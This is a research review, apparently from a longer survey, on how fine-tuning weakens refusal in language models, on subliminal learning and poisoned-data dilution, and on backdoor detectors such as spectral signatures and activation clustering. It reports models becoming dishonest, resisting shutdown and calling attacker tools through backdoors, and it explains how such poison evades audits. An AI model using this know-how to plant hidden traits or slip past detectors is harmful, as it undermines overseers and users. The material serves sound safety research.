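Openly harmful training may do deeper damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, it rotated the directions associated with harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees, a much larger internal change than Zhang and colleagues saw after harmless training. However, a rotated direction can still separate harmful from harmless requests.

### Does it matter which examples conflict?

If gradient conflict fully explained why refusal weakens, examples with little conflict should be safe to train on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by ranking Alpaca examples in two ways and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that ranked lowest. The table gives attack success rates for the original model and for two versions with extra refusal training, both of which started at 0%.

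| Starting model | 100 random examples | Lowest by similarity to harmful data | Lowest by outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The paper states that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but its table covers only the random and low-ranked sets. The highest rate in the study, 85.7%, came from 100 unselected examples and the model with 256 extra safety examples. The researchers conclude that conflict affects the severity of the damage but isn't necessary for it.

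The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak because neither ranking measures conflict with refusal well. The first, as the paper describes it, compares examples only with harmful data. He and colleagues found this comparison unreliable unless it also included refusals. When it did, their 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of only 3.8%. The second ranking, from Guan and colleagues, measures how strongly an example affects the model's fit to that same example, not how much it conflicts with safety.

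With a better ranking, researchers can find fine-tuning data that doesn't weaken refusal. Zhang and colleagues scored Alpaca examples by how far their answers lay along the compliance direction, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 11.0% before training to 0.75%, while random examples raised it to 26.25%. They used LoRA, so it is unclear whether low-scoring data would be equally safe with full fine-tuning. The routing study shows that unselected ordinary data can break refusal, but it doesn't rule out gradient conflict as part of the reason.

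### Why random data did so much more damage here

Other studies found far smaller effects from random examples. The table compares results for random Alpaca data, either as attack success rates (percentages) or as mean harmfulness scores from 1 to 5.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Examples | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | full | 100 | 0% → 13.0% |
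| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | full | 100 | 1.18 → 1.13 |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | full | 100 | 1.11 → 1.76 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | full | 100 | 1.24 → 2.92 |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | full | 100 | 6.2% → 75.4% |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 100 | 6.2% → 2.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 1,000 | 7.9% → 5.2% |

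The last three rows use the same model and the same 330 harmful requests, so the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA probably accounts for most of the difference among them. That choice can't explain the gap between the first row and the fifth, because He and colleagues also changed all the weights, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as the routing study.

The remaining possible explanations are the starting model and the way each study measured harm. He and colleagues counted only responses with the worst score, while the routing study counted every response that its judge called unsafe. But the results of Guan and colleagues, who used the same 330 requests as the routing study, suggest that the measure isn't the main reason. Their mean score of 1.13 means that at most 13% of responses scored above 1, so even a much looser standard would not have produced a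 rate near 75%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which He and colleagues describe as rigorously safety-tuned, seems to lose less of its safety behavior when fine-tuned on random data than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does.

Extra refusal training did not reliably help the models keep refusing after fine-tuning. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples refused everything before fine-tuning but was more compliant afterward than the original model. In a version trained on preferences (DPO), compliance rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of safety afterward.

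The routing study's full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples. After 5,000, it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer who checked general ability would probably reject such a model. This fits Kim and colleagues' argument that poor training settings cause much of the reported safety damage. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7b-Chat's attack success rate after one pass through Alpaca ranged from about 16% to 46%, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

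The measured effect also depends on which harmful requests are used. On the StrongREJECT test, Meta's original Llama model resisted 44.8% of harmful requests, and a version trained on about 10,000 extra refusals resisted 90.5%. After harmless fine-tuning, that version resisted 47.0%. By this measure, the fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of the extra safety training.

### How much refusal comes back

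*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both its Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing the weights, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with about 10,000.

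They take this as evidence that the model's safety knowledge survives, because a fixed phrase adds no such knowledge. But in experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, base models with no safety training also became much safer when their answers began with a refusal. The phrase may work simply because text that starts with a refusal tends to continue as one.

The recovery from 10 examples is more impressive, but it was not tested on harmless requests, which a model may also start refusing after brief training on refusals alone. The routing study tested general ability after recovery from 5,000 harmless examples and found little change on most tests. The exception was a test of yes-or-no questions, where the Llama and Qwen versions with about 10,000 extra refusals scored 10.6 and 13.0 points lower.

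If harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm in place, "stripping" is too strong a word for what it does to safety. Fine-tuning would instead weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which a short repair can restore. This helps a company that damages its model by accident and notices, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest customer, who has no reason to make the repair.

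The same reasoning applies to harmful abilities, which safety training may suppress without removing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by deleting weights involved in producing harmful answers and then fine-tuning the models on Dolly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.036 with the weights deleted and 0.300 with them intact. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the scores were 0.153 and 0.224. Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to bring out abilities the model already has, and removing some of them beforehand limits the damage, though less in the larger model.

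### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

If refusal fails because small weight changes disturb a few sharp directions, then restricting the changes with LoRA should help. So should sharpness-aware training, which avoids sharp regions by searching for weights where the loss stays low after a small disturbance. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested LoRA and ASAM, an adaptive form of sharpness-aware training. Each cell gives the attack success rate after 100 Alpaca examples, followed by the rate after 5,000.

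| Starting model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 75.4% → 71.2% | 2.4% → 44.8% | 63.3% → 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6% → 67.6% | 11.0% → 31.2% | 42.1% → 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5, original | 63.6% → 57.9% | 4.5% → 9.1% | 32.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 67.5% → 57.6% | 2.5% → 16.7% | 24.5% → 34.2% |

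LoRA protected the models well when there was little data, but less well as the data grew. ASAM helped Qwen more than Llama and was less effective than LoRA throughout. The original Qwen model's low rate after 5,000 examples may rise with more data. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and the rate on the same requests rose from 9.3% after 1,000 random Alpaca examples to 51.4% after 10,000. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 5.2% to 34.5%.

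The LoRA results are also closer to what a real customer might deploy. After 5,000 examples, the original Llama model trained with LoRA still scored 65.3% on MMLU but now answered 44.8% of harmful requests, so a general ability test would give little warning of the safety loss. The routing study attributes the late damage to the gradual build-up of small weight changes. This explanation fits the trend, but the researchers report no measurements of the model's internal state at that stage to confirm it.

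### Which explanation fits which models

The evidence favors a combination of shallow alignment and output routing. In the most closely studied Llama models, which have 7 to 8 billion weights, harmless fine-tuning mainly changes how the answer begins and leaves much of the model's recognition of harm intact. The most direct test of any of the four explanations was on Llama 2, where protecting the first tokens prevented most of the damage. Internal measurements on Llama 3 and 3.1 are consistent with this account. Qwen2.5 loses and regains refusal in a similar way, but the evidence for that model is mostly behavioral.

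Gradient conflict explains why some harmless datasets do far more damage than others, which the other accounts leave open. It may matter most when training is gentle, as with LoRA or a heavily safety-tuned model, because harsh training can break refusal with almost any data. Wang and colleagues add that the damage grows when training makes the model answer harmless requests it used to refuse and offers no easy shortcut. This would be compatible with a general change in how the model begins its answers. The curvature account could explain why damage appears so suddenly, but no one has measured its central quantity.

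No one has tested any of these explanations by measuring the internals of a leading commercial model. Shallow alignment may also be a poor explanation for models whose developers reward safe and helpful answers instead of refusals, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5, because the safety of such an answer depends on much more than its first few words.

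## Experiments where no single example reveals the effect

The experiments so far measured whether a model stops refusing harmful requests. Harm from this kind of damage depends on a user making such a request. Fine-tuning can also give a model a new bad tendency, such as dishonesty, that shows up when people ask ordinary questions. The attack success rate covers only harmful requests, so it would miss a model that refuses all of them but misleads users about other things.

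Either outcome can come from data in which no individual example looks wrong. For refusal, *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) points to programs that pick fine-tuning examples automatically. A program that selects for variety may keep the same range of topics but change how the chosen answers handle refusals. Most research on hidden effects is about new tendencies, and its implications for refusal are less clear.

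### Visibly flawed data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a useful contrast because its cause is visible in the data. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists this result among the best-known cases of training data with unexpected effects.

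*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) illustrates the finding with a few lines of code for a login page. The code pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database query, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Any programmer with some security training would notice the flaw. A provider could reject such examples as bad code without knowing what else they do to a model, and researchers can try to trace the misalignment back to particular examples. The effect spreads surprisingly far from such a narrow fault. In the experiments below, the individual examples often have no fault at all.

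### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) summarizes the design. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by using a system prompt to make it love owls. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and keep only replies in the right format. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on these number lists and ask for its favorite animal. The student can end up preferring owls, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. Misaligned behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

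According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. The signal can be hidden in data other than numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also used lists of chemical elements, solutions to school math problems and Python code, and found that the student often picks up a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. In one case, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's did. A test for one specific trait could therefore miss a real change.

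The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start with weights *θ*₀, and suppose that the teacher acquires its trait through a small weight change *δ*. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one step of size *η* to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output, its weights change by

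$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The dot product can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. For example, suppose a model has two weights. The numbers it writes depend on the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls depends only on the second. If the teacher's second weight rises by 0.2, the sum also rises by 0.2. A student trained on the numbers matches the new sum by raising each weight by 0.1, so it gains half of the teacher's increased preference for owls. A student that started from different weights would have a different *J*, and the dot product could be negative.

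This argument applies to small steps and a teacher with changed weights. It doesn't show that the student will acquire a noticeable amount of the trait. In the commonly studied version, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so the argument doesn't directly apply.

Zhao and Zhong cite two studies that found the effect brittle, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it, in its title, to low-rank training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a Gemma model could also acquire a hidden trait through full fine-tuning, but usually lost it later in training. Their LoRA students never acquired the trait from number lists when trained with a simpler algorithm than the usual one. Hu and colleagues, however, trained only the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors and produced the effect in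 models that had seemed immune. A failed attempt with one training method is therefore weak evidence that a dataset carries no hidden trait.

### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which also covers teachers that differ only in their prompt. It starts from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. Write *s* for a system prompt, *x* for a request and *y* for an answer. To a good approximation, there are vectors *φ*(*s*) and *ψ*(*x*,*y*) such that

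$$\log p(y\mid x,s)\approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y).$$

The system prompt and the training example each become a list of numbers (a vector), and the dot product of the two vectors gives the log-probability of the answer. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) puts the length of these vectors at about 10,000, which is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. This is called the log-linear account because the log-probability is linear in each vector.

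The account adds the hypothesis that fine-tuning hardly changes *ψ* and mainly moves *φ*(∅), the vector for the empty system prompt. Training on an example pushes *φ*(∅) toward that example's *ψ*. An instruction *s*, such as "You love owls", moves the model in the direction *v* = *φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅). Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all of them lean slightly toward or away from *v*. Fine-tuning on a dataset of examples that lean toward *v* moves the model in roughly that direction, so it behaves as if it had been given the instruction.

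Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to *v* and otherwise points in a random direction. Averaging the examples largely cancels the random parts but keeps the small shared part, so the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to *v*. Yet each example on its own is almost entirely unrelated to owls.

Subliminal learning is a special case of this. Instructing a teacher model to love owls makes some number lists more likely, so the lists it writes lean toward *v* on average.

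The account also predicts that text can carry a trait even if no teacher wrote it. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on an existing public preference dataset. For each target behavior, they chose a subset that leaned toward it and left out examples that openly displayed it. Depending on the target, models trained on these subsets mentioned a particular animal in unrelated answers, replied in a foreign language although all the training data was in English, or answered like a tyrant. Shetty gives the example of a model that mentioned an elephant when asked for budgeting advice. The subsets also affected models outside the family used to choose them.

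Preference data worked better than ordinary question-and-answer data. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest this is because the differences between better and worse answers point in more varied directions, which leaves more to choose from. They also prove that, under the log-linear approximation and some further conditions, preference training on such a subset shifts the model in a direction correlated with the instruction's effect.

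The transfer between model families seems to conflict with subliminal learning's need for a shared starting point. Differences in the training text may explain this. Hu and colleagues note that hidden traits can pass between different models when the requests cover a broad range of subjects. Number lists are narrow, and they may carry a signal that only a near copy of the teacher can learn.

None of these experiments targeted a loss of refusal. The argument that small effects add up across examples should apply to refusal too, and it resembles the reasoning behind gradient matching. If each example leans only slightly toward a behavior, removing the few worst examples would not help much. A provider who suspects a particular behavior could measure how far the whole dataset leans toward it, but there are far too many possible behaviors to check.

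### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding good data to bad increases the harm. In their main experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher with instructions to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. None of these poisoned examples contained a word of German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

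The table shows four of their experiments. The rates are for test inputs that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behavior measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from the German-speaking teacher | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | The name Michael | Answers as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
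| Answers that game a grading rule | A system prompt asking for such answers | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits mislabeled as 7 | A white patch in the corner | Other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for safety. Its poisoned examples are low-stakes tasks in which the assistant satisfies the stated grading rule instead of doing the task well. Each came with an "inoculation prompt", a system prompt that explicitly asks for the bad behavior. Developers use such prompts hoping the model will show the behavior only when asked. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt.

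All the training sets in that experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture with 20% poisoned data contained about 194 poisoned examples. Under the inoculation prompt, training on this mixture still led to more than twice as many misaligned answers as training on 970 poisoned examples. Under the normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training. Under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt, it was 9.5%. These figures are averages over three runs, each measured at its worst point during training, so a finished model might give somewhat fewer misaligned answers.

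More training doesn't explain the results. A student that trained on the poisoned number lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required still gave no German answers, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. The trigger was essential, since the German answers disappeared in all nine versions the researchers tried when they removed all names from the prompts. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When Alpaca's general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. In the experiment with the grading rule, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with Alpaca and 6.0% with GSM8K math problems.

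#### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. A poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Both are always present together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Let *u* be the share of the trait that the fitted model attributes to the task and *v* the share that it attributes to the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned examples and *n*꜀ clean examples of the same task, the best fit minimizes

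$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2.$$

The first term is small when the two shares together account for the trait in the poisoned data. The second makes it costly to attribute the trait to the task, because the clean examples contain the task without the trait. The constants *a* and *c* represent the tendency of training to stay close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, since the task makes up most of the text and the trigger is only a name, so a smaller adjustment is enough to tie the trait to the task. The solution for the trigger is

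$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so *v* is the share of the trait that a user would see. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (*u*) | Attributed to the trigger (*v*) |
|---|---|---|
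| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

Without clean data, nearly all of the trait becomes tied to the task, and it does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, leaving the trigger. The full model multiplies *n*꜀ by a similarity between 0 and 1 when clean data only partly resembles the poisoned task. Unrelated data has a similarity of 0, so it has no effect.

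Turner and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they planted backdoors in image classifiers using correctly labeled images. They resolved it by making the birds harder to recognize. Clean examples can have a similar effect without any change to the poisoned ones.

The regression model is incomplete, however. It implies that poisoned data alone cannot push *v* above about 3%, but a Gemma model trained only on 100,000 poisoned number lists reached 74.0% German answers in one run. The regression model also leaves out the training algorithm, which had a large effect in the experiments.

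#### Auditing data in isolation

A provider might vet a new batch of data by fine-tuning a test model on it and checking the result. If the batch were the answers that game a grading rule, the test model would have given misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model, and the batch would probably have passed. The harm appears only after the provider mixes the batch with similar clean data, and even then a test would have to include the trigger or something like it to detect the harm. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that mark where an example came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

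Later training can also bring out a hidden effect. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call a tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a provider who tested the model only at that point would have found almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% on separate test inputs. The tool could always return correct answers, so calling it earned the model more reward.

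Neither study examines an ordinary loss of refusal. The dilution effect needs a trigger that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, while the harmless data in earlier experiments weakened refusal without one. A customer's dataset could still contain a trigger by accident, for example if all the examples from one source use the same template.

### Reading a hidden trait out of a dataset

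If a trait is spread across thousands of examples, a detector may do better by examining them together. Hu and colleagues built a method called SALVE, which tries to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words. It looks for the system prompt that makes the answers in the dataset most probable. When a teacher with system prompt *s*\* wrote the answers, the expected loss under any other prompt *s* is

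$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on *s*. The second measures how much the answers under *s* differ from the teacher's, and is zero when *s* is the teacher's own prompt. A perfect search would therefore recover that prompt from the number lists alone.

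Searching all possible text is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search. It first uses gradients to find a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that replaces the words of a system prompt and makes the dataset as probable as possible. It then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words. The model's replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

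Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The best competing method succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven others failed every time. Given the recovered prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the teacher's real prompt and 4% for no prompt. SALVE's prompts were also readable sentences, while several competing methods returned strings of unrelated words and symbols.

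SALVE also worked on the preference data of Aden-Ali and colleagues, and on mixtures of number lists and unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed the student's behavior. It was less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal activations instead of its prompt. It also sometimes identified a trait in data that had no effect on the student. The trait is in the data and another way of training might transmit it, so such a result isn't exactly a false alarm, but it doesn't show that a particular customer's model will change.

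The main test favored a detector because one short instruction had shaped every example and the task itself had little content to describe. For a real customer's dataset, the prompt that best predicts the answers might just describe the customer's business. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports another method that identified a hidden trait in poisoned data without being told what to look for. That work also used a controlled case, with both poisoned and clean versions of the data.

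### Real training data and larger models

There is less evidence for hidden effects in large commercial models than the number of experiments suggests. Subliminal learning worked in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the experiments used number lists that researchers had made for the purpose. Aden-Ali and colleagues used real preference data, but they deliberately chose which part to train on. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. Their summary, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), describes the result as one for small models and for datasets they constructed.

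At least one case comes from a deployed commercial model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, that a dataset of business skills used in training had made the model more dishonest. The data looked ordinary and nobody had planted the effect, so hidden side effects can occur without an attacker. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

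Ye and colleagues also produced 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but each bring out one of eight unwanted behaviors, including resistance to being shut down. They developed the datasets on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and many also affected larger models and models from other families. To be included, a dataset had to raise the behavior clearly above its usual rate and produce it in at least three test responses. This is a fairly low threshold, so some of the effects may be small.

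They then asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 datasets and predict the side effects. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. Human review therefore offers little protection against this kind of data. A strong model that reads many examples together does much better, but a provider screening real data has no short list of possible side effects to choose from.

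## Tests of spectral signatures and activation clustering

A detector can also examine a whole dataset without reading its text, by looking for unusual patterns in the representations a model computes for the examples. The two best-known methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018. Both were designed to find backdoors planted in classifiers with mislabeled examples. Harmless data that weakens refusal has no trigger or wrong label, so how well each method detects it depends largely on how much the method relies on those features.

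### How spectral signatures work

A classifier trained on backdoored data has a strong reason to represent the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that poisoned examples should therefore lie off to one side of the clean examples with the same label. Their method has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
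2. Take the representation *r*ᵢ of every example with a given label, from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the average representation *r̄* from each.
4. Find the top singular vector *v* of the centered representations, which is the direction along which they vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, *τ*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)·*v*)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

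The defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as the maximum number of poisoned ones they expect. This requires a rough estimate of the poison rate, and at least a third of the removed examples will be clean.

Suppose each representation is a single number, and each example's score is its squared distance from the mean. If nine examples are at 0 and one is at 10, the mean is 1. The nine examples each score 1, while the odd one scores 81 and stands out. If all ten are at 10, the mean is 10 and every score is 0. A dishonest customer who chooses the whole dataset can produce the second case, because the method measures distance from the rest of the data, not from known-safe data. The method also fails on an even split. With five examples at 0 and five at 10, the mean is 5 and every example scores 25.

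Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poison is far enough from the clean data. Let *ε* be the poisoned share, which must be below one half. Let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and Δ the distance between the two groups' averages. The scores then separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

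The poison adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is much larger than the natural variation, *v* points roughly along that line. If it is smaller, *v* may follow some ordinary difference between examples, and the scores then do little to identify poison.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most runs, ten or fewer of the poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean examples more varied. It failed on raw pixels, so it depends on a network that has learned to represent the trigger.

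### How activation clustering works

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from a similar idea. A backdoored network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label, but for different reasons, and its activations should reflect the difference. Their method also has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset.
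2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every example.
3. Group the examples by class.
4. Reduce the activations in each group to about ten numbers per example.
5. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centers and assigns each example to the nearer one.
6. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means divides every group, whether or not it contains poison. The simplest check is the size of the smaller cluster. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split between about 50/50 and 70/30, while the smaller cluster in a poisoned class usually made up about the same share of the class as the poison did. This check assumes that poison is a minority of its class and that the defender knows roughly how large its share is.

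Chen and colleagues got better results by retraining the model without the suspect cluster and using the new model to classify that cluster. If the cluster consists of stop signs labeled as speed limit signs, the new model classifies them as stop signs. This method tests for wrong labels. A cluster of correctly labeled poison would probably pass, because the new model's predictions would match the labels.

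When the poisoned examples were mislabeled, clustering identified them with nearly 100% accuracy among handwritten digits and made no mistakes on traffic signs. A text experiment used positive movie reviews with an added signature and a negative label. These reviews made up 10% of the negative class, and clustering found all of them with no false positives.

### Poison that isn't a distinct minority

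*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 pictures, using a bright square as the trigger. All the poison in each dataset had the same label, so it made up a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. The table gives averages over five runs. The poisoned shares of the class are calculated from the class sizes Tamang reports.

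| Images | Poison in the dataset | Poison in its class | AUC, spectral signatures | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.0% |

In the last row, spectral signatures performed close to chance and clustering flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images. Clustering probably failed because Tamang set it to flag a cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the example of five at 0 and five at 10 predicts this result, because when half of a class is poison, both halves are equally far from the average.

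The smaller declines in the table are less worrying than they look. Tamang ranked each image within its own class, so the most unusual images in clean classes can rank as high as the poison. Even if every poison outranked every clean image in its class, the AUC for X-rays with 10% poison could only reach about 0.90, and the measured 0.894 is almost that high. For CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the limit is about 0.78, so the measured 0.545 is a real failure. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged at least 3% of the images in two of the five runs and none in the other three, which is unexplained.

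Correctly labeled poisons can also evade detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of which were its own correctly labeled poisons. The researchers specified which class contained the poison and used the detector to flag 135 images. It found no poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for the best pair. A random choice of 135 images would include about 17 poisons on average, so these poisons seem to have been less unusual than ordinary images. Outlier filters also failed on the gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues.

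### Tests on code models

Most tests on models that generate text use computer code. These models have no small set of classes, so researchers usually apply the detectors to the whole dataset as one group, and they must also choose a representation. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) poisoned 5% of 10,000 examples and found that word counts and input embeddings did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The encoder's output separated them for one model design but not for another. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also scored examples along several top singular vectors, because poisoned code may differ from clean code in more than one direction.

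*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) tested spectral signatures on a code-completion model with 350 million weights. The poisoned data trained the model to suggest insecure code in files that contained a certain comment, such as a license notice. Discarding the 2% of the training data with the highest scores removed at least 50% of the poisoned samples for every attack but one. Discarding about 3% raised that share to 80%.

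The exception was an attack in which the trigger contains numbers that specify which words the model should copy from elsewhere in the file. Discarding 2% of the data removed 31% of these poisons, and removing 80% of them would have required discarding 67% of the data. The text the model learns to produce differs from one poison to the next, so there may be no single direction for the method to find.

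Removing half of the poison might not help much. In the same study, halving the poison from 2% to 1% of the data reduced the share of insecure completions only from 66% to 64% for one vulnerability and from 68% to 65% for another. The recall figures may be optimistic because Rubel and colleagues made their poisons from 40 original files per vulnerability, with 70 altered copies of each, and near-copies have similar representations. Unlike Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, they did not find that extra singular vectors made the method much more precise.

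#### Poison without a trigger

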